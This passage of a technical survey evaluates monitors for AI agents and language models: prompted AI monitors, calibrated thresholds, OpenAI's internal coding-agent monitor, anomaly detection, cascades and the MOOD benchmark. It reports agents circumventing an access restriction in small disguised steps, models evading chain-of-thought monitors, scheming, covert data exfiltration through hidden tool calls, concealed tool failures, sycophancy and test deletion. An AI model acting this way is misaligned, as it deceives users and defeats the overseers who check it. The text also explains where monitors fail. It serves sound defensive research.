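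A monitor's output can be a single word. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors with a short prompt for a true-or-false answer on whether there was misbehaviour. With a longer version, the monitor also gives a category, a severity and exact quotations from the record. A human reviewer can save time by looking up the quotations instead of reading the whole record. With other prompts, the monitor gives a number, such as the probability that an e-mail is fraudulent, which the operator can compare with a threshold.

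A monitor's instructions can range from narrow to open. The monitor's prompt in *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a calculation error or an endless loop. AlignmentCheck is instructed more openly, to judge only whether an agent's latest step serves some purpose other than the user's.

The operator also decides when the monitor runs. If it runs before each action, it can stop an agent from e-mailing the customer database to a stranger, but the agent has to wait for every check. Wang and colleagues ran their monitor alongside the model, checking each step of the reasoning as it appeared and sending a stop signal when it found a fault. A monitor that runs after the session can't prevent anything in it, but it can use the whole record, including the outcome, without delaying the agent.

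Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on 450 chains of reasoning. It located the faulty step up to 87% of the time, depending on the model they used, and hardly ever flagged correct reasoning. That is a good result for a model with no special training. But the team wrote both the list of faults and the test, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitor can detect faults missing from the list.

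### Policies supplied at run time

A company can also give the monitor its full written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models for this purpose that anyone can download. Each model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. For example, a game forum could supply a policy about posts on cheating, and a review site one about fake reviews.

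A supervised classifier learns a policy from examples labelled according to it, so changing the policy means relabelling and retraining. If a monitor instead reads the policy at run time, the operator can change it by editing the text. For example, an operator who wanted to stop a model from helping stalkers could add a rule in the morning and apply it that afternoon.

The approach uses labels, but not for the new threat. OpenAI developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The model learned from the experts' labels how to apply a policy, and it can then apply policies it was not trained on.

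How well it does so is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of test inputs right, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the model from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard. The measure is strict, because each input came with several policies and a single wrong verdict made the whole answer wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The comparison shows that training a model to apply policies helps, but it gives no recall or false-positive rate for any one policy, which an operator would need.

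OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A run-time policy is therefore most useful soon after someone has described a new threat, before there are enough examples to train on. The model's written explanations also need checking, since OpenAI warns that they can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

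### Why it can work without examples

A language model has already learned from news reports, court cases, security manuals and other text about misconduct. If the instructions mention using company servers for private gain, the model can connect that phrase to a record of someone installing mining software at midnight. The supervised classifier in the earlier example used only the number of gigabytes copied and failed log-ins, but an AI monitor can read the command that starts the miner.

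An operator who gives the monitor an open-ended instruction doesn't need to have thought of mining. It might be enough to ask whether the account's activity makes sense for an employee in the accounts department.

The same general knowledge could reduce false alarms on activity that is new but harmless. To tell the new backup program from the miner, a language model can read the program's name, its settings and the engineer's note about installing it. But an intruder can also write a reassuring note, and text written to mislead the monitor exploits a weakness that the other kinds of monitor mostly lack.

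A monitor's general knowledge helps only if the record contains evidence of the threat and the model can tell that evidence from legitimate work. For example, a monitor that reads only an agent's final report, "all tests pass", cannot detect that the agent deleted a test.

### AutoMonitor-Bench: pairs of good and bad answers

Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 tasks, each with one response that contains misbehaviour and one that doesn't. Because of this pairing, a monitor can't score well by flagging every task on a suspicious topic.

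The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations include helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code. For harmful requests, the researchers took pairs of replies that human raters had already compared.
- Sycophancy means giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it. The researchers asked a model a question with a known answer, then asked again with a hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D." They kept only cases in which the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.
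- Specification gaming means satisfying the way a task is scored while defeating its purpose, like the agent that deletes the failing test. The researchers added a temptation to each task, such as a note that an automatic reviewer would read the author's comments. Two annotators had to agree that the response was gaming and not just a mistake.

They published detailed results for four of the models. With the short prompt, the share of misbehaviour missed and the share of harmless responses flagged were:

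| Monitor | Safety violations: missed / falsely flagged | Sycophancy: missed / falsely flagged | Specification gaming: missed / falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

Every monitor flagged misbehaviour more often than harmless responses in all three categories. The prompt gave no examples or definitions of the categories, so the result supports the claim that a language model can recognise threats nobody has described to it. But the margin was often small. Qwen3-14B flagged 62% of the gaming and 47% of the honest work on the same tasks.

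The monitors also missed different things. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the safety violations, while DeepSeek-V3 missed almost none, so what one model would miss couldn't be predicted from another's results. Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall false-positive rate of 36% is too high an estimate for the service with a million conversations a day, where it would mean 360,000 false alarms a day and about one real alarm in every 4,200. The harmless responses in the benchmark are hard cases. Many come from conversations that begin with a harmful request or contain a temptation to cheat, and ordinary traffic has few of those. Some of the "false" alarms may also be correct, since a response isn't necessarily harmless just because raters preferred it to a worse one. The miss rates are more informative, although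 the four models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may do better.

### The same monitor with different wording

Yang and colleagues also ran the four monitors with the longer prompt, which demands quotations, and with a version of the short prompt that includes a few labelled examples. The overall results were:

| Monitor | Short prompt: missed / falsely flagged | With quotations: missed / falsely flagged | With examples: missed / falsely flagged |
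|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

The longer prompt led three of the four monitors to raise more false alarms, even though it tells them to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence encourages the model to read too much into whatever it can quote. With Qwen3-14B, the prompt reduced both false alarms and missed misbehaviour.

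Requiring quotations raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 85% to 93%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 36% to 58%. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate fell from about 2.4 to 1.6, so each alarm became weaker evidence of misbehaviour. An operator can't predict such effects from a prompt's wording, and so has to measure a new prompt on harmless traffic before using it.

Both of these prompts leave open what counts as misbehaviour, so the experiment doesn't compare an open instruction with a narrow one. Wang and colleagues also didn't include faults outside their list. In principle, a list should help the monitor catch the threats it names, while an open question lets it flag others but has vaguer limits and produces more false alarms. Sumers and colleagues' prompt for computer use combines the two, which is a reasonable compromise, but the explosives case is the only evidence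 for it.

### Training a monitor on known misbehaviour

Since open prompts produce so many errors, an operator might prefer to train the monitor. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different subsets of 153,581 labelled responses. Before training, it missed 59% of the safety violations in code. After training on violations of the same type, it missed none and flagged only 3% of the harmless code.

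Yang and colleagues then tested the monitors on specification gaming, which the training data didn't include. The model trained on code violations missed 86% of the gaming in programming tasks. The version trained on the full collection missed 70%, and the original model missed 49%. They conclude that training on known misbehaviour doesn't reliably help a model detect other kinds. Supervised classifiers had a similar problem with later malware.

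The figures for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, complicate this conclusion. Before training on code violations, it flagged 57% of the gaming in code and 47% of the honest work, little better than chance. After training, it flagged 10% of the gaming and 1% of the honest work. Training seems to have made the model flag far less of everything without destroying its ability to tell the two apart, though a monitor that catches only 10% of a new kind of threat still offers little protection. Comparing both versions at the same false-positive rate would have been more informative.

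### Scores that cluster on a few values

A monitor that answers only true or false has no threshold to adjust. Asking for a probability only partly solves this, because language models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o how likely it was that each of several thousand public e-mails was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, and GPT-4o used 10. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on labelled e-mails, gave 1,176 different values.

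With so few values, the operator may not be able to get the false-positive rate they want. If 4% of harmless e-mails score 0.7 or more and 0.8% score 0.8 or more, no threshold gives 1%. Bista and colleagues set a threshold on one set of e-mails to get a rate of 1%, but Claude's rate on new e-mails was 4.0%. Two standard methods for correcting a model's probabilities made no difference, because they change the numbers without separating e-mails that have the same score.

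The researchers then used a stricter method, conformal calibration. It takes n harmless e-mails, scores them, and calculates for each new e-mail

p = (1 + number of harmless e-mails that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

The e-mail raises an alarm if p is at most 0.01, which with 2,000 harmless e-mails means that no more than 19 of them scored at least as high. This guarantees an average false-positive rate of at most 1%, provided that new harmless e-mails come from the same mix as the 2,000. The guarantee no longer holds if users change their habits.

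Claude's false-positive rate fell to 0.8% and its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, well below the target, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because there was no usable threshold in between. Averaging several answers helps by creating intermediate values, but the operator pays for each extra reading. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, recall was 28.5% with one answer per e-mail and 73.2% with the average of three, both at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

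These recall figures don't apply to novel threats. About 71% of the "phishing" e-mails were ordinary spam, and the collections are old and public. The problem with round numbers should apply more widely, although newer models may give finer scores.

A threshold also applies only to the model version it was set for. The evidence for this is from essay marking, so it applies to monitors only by analogy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that language models differ in how severely they mark and that one model's marks shifted substantially between versions. With a fixed pass mark, the most severe model in one comparison wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-marked essays reduced that to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%. A security team should expect to set its monitor's threshold again when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

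*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for monitoring a model while it runs and found that a fixed, calibrated threshold was simple and effective. The paper adds that the quality of the score limits how well such a monitor can work. Calibration can control false alarms, but it doesn't improve a language model's ability to recognize threats.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

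Most of this evidence comes from collected examples. The best-known AI monitor on real agents is the one OpenAI uses on its own staff's coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives the details the company released in March. The monitor is a prompted version of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and their results, and looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and staff review the suspicious cases.

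The system covered more than 99.9% of this traffic, and the rest was mainly in unusual or local set-ups. In five months it raised roughly 1,000 moderate alarms across tens of millions of runs. That is six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a file in small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong, before switching to a method that respected the restriction. A monitor that judged each step separately could easily have missed this. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

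The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, but its recall could still be low, because employees report only the incidents they notice. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees reported ten of the obvious ones. If the monitor flagged all 20 obvious incidents and eight of the subtle ones, it would have flagged every reported case, but its recall would be only 28%.

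The number of reports also matters, and Tarre doesn't give it. Even if employees reported incidents at random, a monitor with 75% recall would flag all of them about one time in 18 if there were ten reports. With 100 reports, flagging all of them would be practically impossible.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in open-ended traffic. Its latest monitor had a perfect score in a separate test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company notes that this was easier than real use in several respects. The absence of alarms at the highest level is also hard to interpret, because it would be expected both if no agent was scheming and if the monitor couldn't recognise scheming. The deployment does show that an AI monitor can run on nearly all of a large company's agent traffic without overwhelming the reviewers,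 and that it finds incidents that staff would probably have overlooked.

### Long records

An agent that works for hours produces a record far longer than most conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built for long tasks and gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. Each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. Before restoring limited access, the company turned the incidents into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs. OpenAI says the monitor must also consider what outcome the actions are working towards.

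A harmless-looking command in the third hour of an agent's run may matter only because of a file the agent created in the first hour. The natural way to detect such a distributed pattern is to read the whole run, but the run may not fit into the monitor's input. An operator can split the record, which loses connections between the parts, or summarise it, as Anthropic does for computer use, which loses whatever the summary leaves out.

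### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that waits to read the whole run also can't stop an agent early. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads only the finished record processes 100,000 tokens. If it instead rereads the record so far before every step, it processes 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second and so on, for a total of 5,050,000, about 50 times as many. Operators can reduce this work by storing intermediate calculations for text the monitor has already processed, or by checking only risky actions, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company.

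At some recent product launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning. Anthropic's probe-based cascade adds about 1% to the computing of the model it protects. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but a reasoning model clearly needs more computing because it may write hundreds of words before each verdict, while a probe does one short calculation per token. OpenAI sometimes lets the larger model run in the background while the user continues. It also reduces the load by having small classifiers choose the content that the larger model reads, so a new kind of threat that the classifiers miss never reaches the model that might have recognised it.

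In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the freely downloadable models, which are tempting as cheaper monitors, missed a large share of the misbehaviour. The standard version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, missed markedly more than the version that writes out its reasoning first, but there was little difference between two comparable DeepSeek models.

### Errors that the monitor shares with the agent

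A language model that checks another language model may make the same mistakes. If a coding agent wrongly concludes that it may use an old password from a public file, a monitor trained on similar text may reach the same conclusion.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, their measure comes down to

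similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of threats. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of threats, their similarity is 0, and only 1% of threats get past both. If their similarity is 0.5, they agree on 91% of threats and 5.5% get past both. The second monitor then catches only 45% of the threats the first one misses, even though it catches 90% of threats overall.

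Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from another company's model, Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct compared with 41%. More accurate models also tend to resemble the markers more, which could explain part of the pattern. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the marker.

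An operator could respond by choosing a monitor from a different developer. This probably helps, but perhaps less than it used to. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. They note that this is a correlation and don't know what causes it.

Applying a result about exam questions to monitoring is an inference, since misgrading an answer because the grader would have given it too isn't quite the same as failing to notice a theft. Still, the result matters for novel threats, because an operator who relies on the monitor's general knowledge has no labelled examples that would reveal a mistake the monitor shares with the agent. It also complicates the choice of monitor, because a company's most capable model is usually the best at following a complicated record but is also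 likely to have the most in common with the agents. OpenAI accepts that risk in return for capability when it uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its own coding agents.

### Reliance on written reasoning

Reading an agent's chain of thought can show why it took an action when the action alone doesn't. If an agent deletes a log file, its commands don't show whether it was tidying up or hiding evidence, but reasoning such as "the user will see the failed attempt unless I remove this" shows that it was hiding evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

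Reading an agent's chain of thought is particularly useful against a new kind of threat, because the monitor doesn't have to recognise the technique if the agent has written down its purpose. But this works only when the text is available and reflects what determines the agent's actions. An operator who rents an agent from another company may never receive its chain of thought, and human intruders have none to read. Agents may also come to write down less of the reasoning that determines their actions. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that models of its new GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests in which researchers told the model to try.

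Operators can measure how much a monitor depends on an agent's chain of thought by running the monitor on the same test cases with and without it. If recall drops from 90% to 40% without the chain of thought, 40% is the figure to plan with for any agent whose reasoning is missing or unreliable.

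## Combining the methods and testing them on threats left out of training

An operator can run a supervised classifier, an anomaly detector and an AI monitor on the same traffic, hoping that one will catch what another misses. To find out whether this works for novel threats, researchers need labeled test cases that the systems' builders didn't prepare for.

### Held-out tests, later data and planted cases

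A company with records of data theft, password guessing and cryptocurrency mining can run a held-out test by training a classifier on theft and guessing and measuring its recall on mining. It can then repeat the test, leaving out each of the other two in turn. The separate results are more useful than their average. If recall is 90% on guessing, 85% on theft and 5% on mining, the average is 60%, which is far from all three results, and nobody knows which kind the next threat will resemble.

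The result also depends on what counts as a separate kind of threat. A classifier trained on one program that floods websites with requests may catch another such program because their traffic looks alike, so leaving the second program out of training tests only whether the classifier can detect a variant. Knowledge of the omitted threat can also influence detection in other ways. A company that has already dealt with a cryptocurrency miner will probably record processor load, and a language model was probably trained on text about mining even if none of the company's labelled examples include it.

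Researchers can instead train on data up to a certain date and test on what came later, as Pendlebury and colleagues did with Android malware. The new threats in such a test are ones that attackers really used. Harmless activity also changes over time, so the test measures false alarms on new harmless activity, which a held-out test usually doesn't. But many of the later threats are variants of earlier ones, and any threat that nobody has discovered counts as harmless.

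Planted test cases measure the whole process, including whether anyone reads the alarm. Staff might run mining software on a company server without telling the reviewers, then time the response. Staff can only plant threats they can think of, though, and a small number of cases is weak evidence. If a monitor catches all 20 planted cases, its true recall on cases like these could still be as low as 86%, because a monitor with that recall would catch all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

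### CICIDS2017 with three attacks left out

Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, left three attacks out of training in a test on CICIDS2017, a public collection of about 2.8 million records of network connections. Two of the attacks, Slowloris and Slowhttptest, tie up a web server by keeping many slow connections open. The third, Bot, is traffic from hijacked computers.

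They trained two neural networks as supervised classifiers on ordinary traffic and 11 other attacks. They also trained two anomaly detectors, a one-class method and the local outlier factor (LOF), on ordinary traffic alone. Their counts of right and wrong verdicts give these rates:

| Method | Recall, other 11 attacks | Recall, 3 attacks left out | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 99% | 17.5% | 0.2% |
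| Convolutional neural network | 99% | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| One-class method | 46% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| LOF | 73% | 38.0% | 16.3% |

Xu and Liu's counts show that LOF caught 5,043 of the 13,261 attacks left out of training, or 38%. Xu and Liu report a recall of 83.7% in their summary, but according to the same counts, that is the share of harmless connections that LOF correctly let through.

The neural networks did much worse on the new attacks, as the tests on later malware would suggest. Nearly all the new attacks the simple network caught were slowloris connections. It caught 37% of those, 3% of Slowhttptest connections and no Bot connections. The training data included other attacks that overload servers, so slowloris may have been partly a variant of those.

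The one-class method's 65% depends heavily on which attacks Xu and Liu left out, so it is weaker evidence for anomaly detection than it looks. The method trained on none of the 14 attacks, so all of them were equally new to it. It caught 95% of Slowhttptest, 4% of Bot and 1% of port scans, in which an intruder looks for open connections on a machine. If Xu and Liu had left out only port scans, the method's result would have been 1%.

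The false-positive rates also differ too much for a fair comparison of recall. On a million harmless connections, the simple network would raise about 2,500 false alarms and the one-class method about 66,500. Recall is about 70 times the false-positive rate for the network and about ten times for the one-class method, so when attacks are rare, an alarm from the network is more likely to be real, even for the new attacks. Xu and Liu conclude that the one-class method is the most practical of the four, but an operator who has to investigate every alarm could reasonably choose the network. Testing all four at the same false-positive rate would have shown whether the one-class method detects new attacks better.

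About 20% of the records in CICIDS2017 are attacks, far more than on a real network, and some attacks have very few records, such as 11 for Heartbleed. Xu and Liu split the records at random, so connections from the same attack probably appear in both the training and test data. This may have inflated the networks' 99% recall on the attacks they trained on. Other researchers have reported wrong labels and badly assembled connection records in the dataset, and Xu and Liu don't describe correcting either problem.

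### Either monitor, or a weighted sum

The simplest way to combine two monitors is to raise an alarm if either one does. Suppose a classifier catches 40% of a new kind of threat and an anomaly detector catches 30%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). If the detector catches only threats that the classifier also catches, together they still catch 40%.

The combined false-positive rate is nearly the sum of the individual rates, so two monitors with a rate of 1% each have a combined rate of up to 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to raise both thresholds, which lowers recall on familiar threats.

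A weighted sum instead combines the scores before applying a single threshold:

score = guard + λ × anomaly

Here "guard" is the guard model's score, "anomaly" is the anomaly detector's score, and λ sets how much the anomaly score counts. The scores can have very different scales. The example below uses a guard model's logit, a Mahalanobis distance, a λ of 0.1 and a threshold of 4.

| Conversation | Guard logit | Distance | Combined score | Alarm? |
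|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | −5 | 60 | 1.0 | No |
| Familiar threat | 3 | 65 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar threat | −3 | 95 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Harmless novelty | −5 | 95 | 4.5 | Yes |

The guard model alone would give the unfamiliar threat a low score. Adding the distance raises an alarm for it, but also for the harmless novelty. With a λ of 0.05 and a threshold of 1, only the two threats would raise alarms. But the operator would need an example of the unfamiliar threat to find those values, and doesn't have one.

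A weighted sum can raise an alarm when both scores are moderately high, even if neither exceeds its own threshold. It can also miss a very unusual event if the guard model's score is low enough to keep the sum below the alarm threshold.

### A cascade on a million conversations

A cascade saves computing and removes false alarms, but its second monitor can't recover anything that the first one doesn't pass on.

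Take the service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are threats. Suppose the first stage passes on 5% of harmless conversations and 95% of threats. The second stage then has to check about 50,000 conversations instead of a million. If it has a false-positive rate of 1% and 90% recall, and the two stages make independent errors, the results are

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 500

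threats caught = 100 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 85

About 15% of alarms are then real. If the operator ran both monitors on everything and raised an alarm whenever either did, they would catch 99 or 100 threats but get about 59,500 false alarms.

Assuming that the two stages make independent errors is optimistic, because both may flag a harmless conversation for the same reason. For example, both may flag a chemistry student's question about a toxic gas because it mentions the gas. The second monitor flags 1% of all harmless conversations, but it receives only the 5% that look most like threats. Its false-positive rate on those could be 10%. At worst, every harmless conversation it would flag is among that 5%, and the rate is 20%.

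| Situation | False alarms a day | Threats caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 500 | 85 | 15% |
| Second stage flags 10% of the harmless conversations it receives | 5,000 | 85 | 1.7% |
| All of the second stage's false alarms pass the first stage | 10,000 | 85 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the first stage saves computing but removes no false alarms. Builders can find out which row is closest to their own system by measuring the second monitor's false-positive rate on harmless conversations that the first monitor sends on to it.

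Shared misses have the opposite effect. Of the 100 threats, the first stage misses five and the second would miss ten. If the five are among the ten, the cascade catches 90 threats, compared with about 85 if the two stages' misses are independent. But if either monitor can raise an alarm, the same overlap raises the number of missed threats from about 0.5 to 5. Language models' tendency to share errors therefore does the most harm when an operator adds a second model to catch what the first one missed.

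The first stage usually limits how many novel threats the cascade can catch. If it passes on only 40% of a new kind of threat, the cascade can't catch more than 40 of the 100, and with 90% recall in the second stage it catches 36. Adding an anomaly detector to the first stage could help. Suppose the detector passes on another 5% of harmless conversations and half of the 60 threats that the first monitor missed. If errors are independent, the cascade then catches 63 threats and raises about 1,000 false alarms, and precision falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%. This is a much better use for an anomaly detector than alerting people directly, provided that the second monitor can recognise when a novel conversation is harmless.

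### MOOD: seven kinds of failure left out of training

Existing guard models are hard to test on threats they have never seen, because companies train them on huge collections of safety data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

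They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the replies really were. This gave 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe for training the guard models. The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data:

- **Jailbreaks** disguise a harmful request, for example by writing it in code.
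- **Missing tools** covers assistants that invent a tool or hide a tool's failure. In one case, a playlist tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool calls** are actions that the user didn't ask for and doesn't hear about. One assistant answers a question about prime numbers while secretly e-mailing the user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code** contains security flaws.
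- **Scheming** means planning harm in written reasoning while trying to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy** means lavish flattery at the expense of the truth.
- **Controlling** replies subtly steer users into choices that harm them.

To check that these failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search a sample of the training data for them. It flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of the guard-model training conversations and each of the other failures in less than 3%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model.

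They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 harmless test conversations similar to those in training. That is only about 22 conversations, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

### What the anomaly scores added

The researchers built a guard model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, and added anomaly scores to it with a weighted sum. For λ, they used the largest value that didn't reduce recall on familiar failures. This avoids tuning the monitor on the failures it is supposed to find unfamiliar. The shares of failures caught were:

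| Test set | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
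| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model's recall fell from 90.8% on familiar failures to an average of 31.3% on unseen ones. Adding both anomaly scores raised recall on unseen failures by about eight percentage points. Recall rose most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 70.0%. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both anomaly scores, because they include the familiar failures.

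The averages depend a lot on the controlling replies, which may have been somewhat familiar. The checking model found them in the training data more often than any other failure, and the guard model caught most of them on its own. For the other six unseen kinds, the average is only 23% for the guard model alone and 31% with both anomaly scores.

An operator could get a similar improvement by accepting more false alarms. On the average that includes familiar failures, the guard model alone reached 44.1% at a false-positive rate of 2%, compared with 45.7% for the guard model with both anomaly scores at 1%. Adding the anomaly scores therefore helped slightly more than doubling the false-positive rate, a useful but modest gain. At a stricter rate of 0.5%, they raised the same average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. The service with a million conversations a day would need a far lower rate than that,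 and MOOD reports no results at such low rates.

None of the monitors caught much insecure code or deception about tools. In the playlist example, too few words are out of place to raise the perplexity much. Perplexity works better on sycophancy because flattery affects many words. The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. Feng and colleagues calculated it from the guard model's activations, and training may have removed distinctions that the model didn't need for its familiar examples. Li and colleagues found that this happened in an image classifier.

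### Extra guard models and small AI monitors

Feng and colleagues also trained five guard models and used the highest of their scores. They hoped the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would give a high score. Average recall on the unseen failures was 29.5%, slightly below the 31.3% of a single guard model. The five models had learned from the same data, so their scores were highly correlated and they mostly made the same mistakes.

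Another method was more like an AI monitor. The researchers trained language models to follow general instructions, without safety examples. They then gave each model a set of rules and asked it to rate conversations from 0 (extreme violation) to 100 (full compliance). The version built from Gemma 2 9B caught 50.1% of familiar failures and an average of 13.6% of unseen ones. It sometimes gave harmless conversations very low ratings, so the researchers had to set an extreme threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. Ratings from the other five model sizes and families caught no failures, even familiar ones.

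These results are weak evidence about the AI monitors that large companies use, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than a commercial reasoning model such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI uses to monitor its coding agents. They do show that a language model that can follow instructions won't necessarily work as a monitor. Still, when Feng and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 9B version how uncertain it was about each conversation and added that to the guard model's score, average recall on the unseen failures rose from 31.3% to 34.0%.

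### More varied training data

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than these did, so they might generalise better. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on the original data plus six of the seven kinds it had left out, then tested them on the seventh. These models might do well only because one of the six kinds resembled the seventh, as the two kinds of deception about tools resemble each other. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guard models on the original data plus one extra kind each, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models not trained on its kind flagged it.

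| Kind left out | Original training | Any of six models with one extra kind | One model with six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| Missing tools | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Hidden tool calls | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Scheming | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Controlling | 83% | 91% | 89% |

Training one model on all six kinds clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, more than similarity to a single kind could explain. On most of the other threats, the two approaches gave similar results. Feng and colleagues conclude that operators shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

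That conclusion is fair, but their figures also support training on varied data. The average in the last column is about 52%, well above the 39.2% that the original guard model reached with both anomaly scores. The comparison in the middle column also favors the separate models, because each has its own false-positive rate of 1%, so six together could flag up to 6% of harmless conversations. An operator with examples of several kinds of failure should probably train on them first and then add anomaly scores. This experiment used guard models alone, so it doesn't show how much the anomaly scores would add after that training.

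### Larger models

Guard models built from Qwen2.5, another open model family, improved with size. Average recall on unseen failures was 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.0% with 7 billion and 28.5% with 32 billion. Adding both anomaly scores to the smallest model raised its average recall to 29.9%, slightly above that of the 32-billion-parameter model, which is about 20 times as large.

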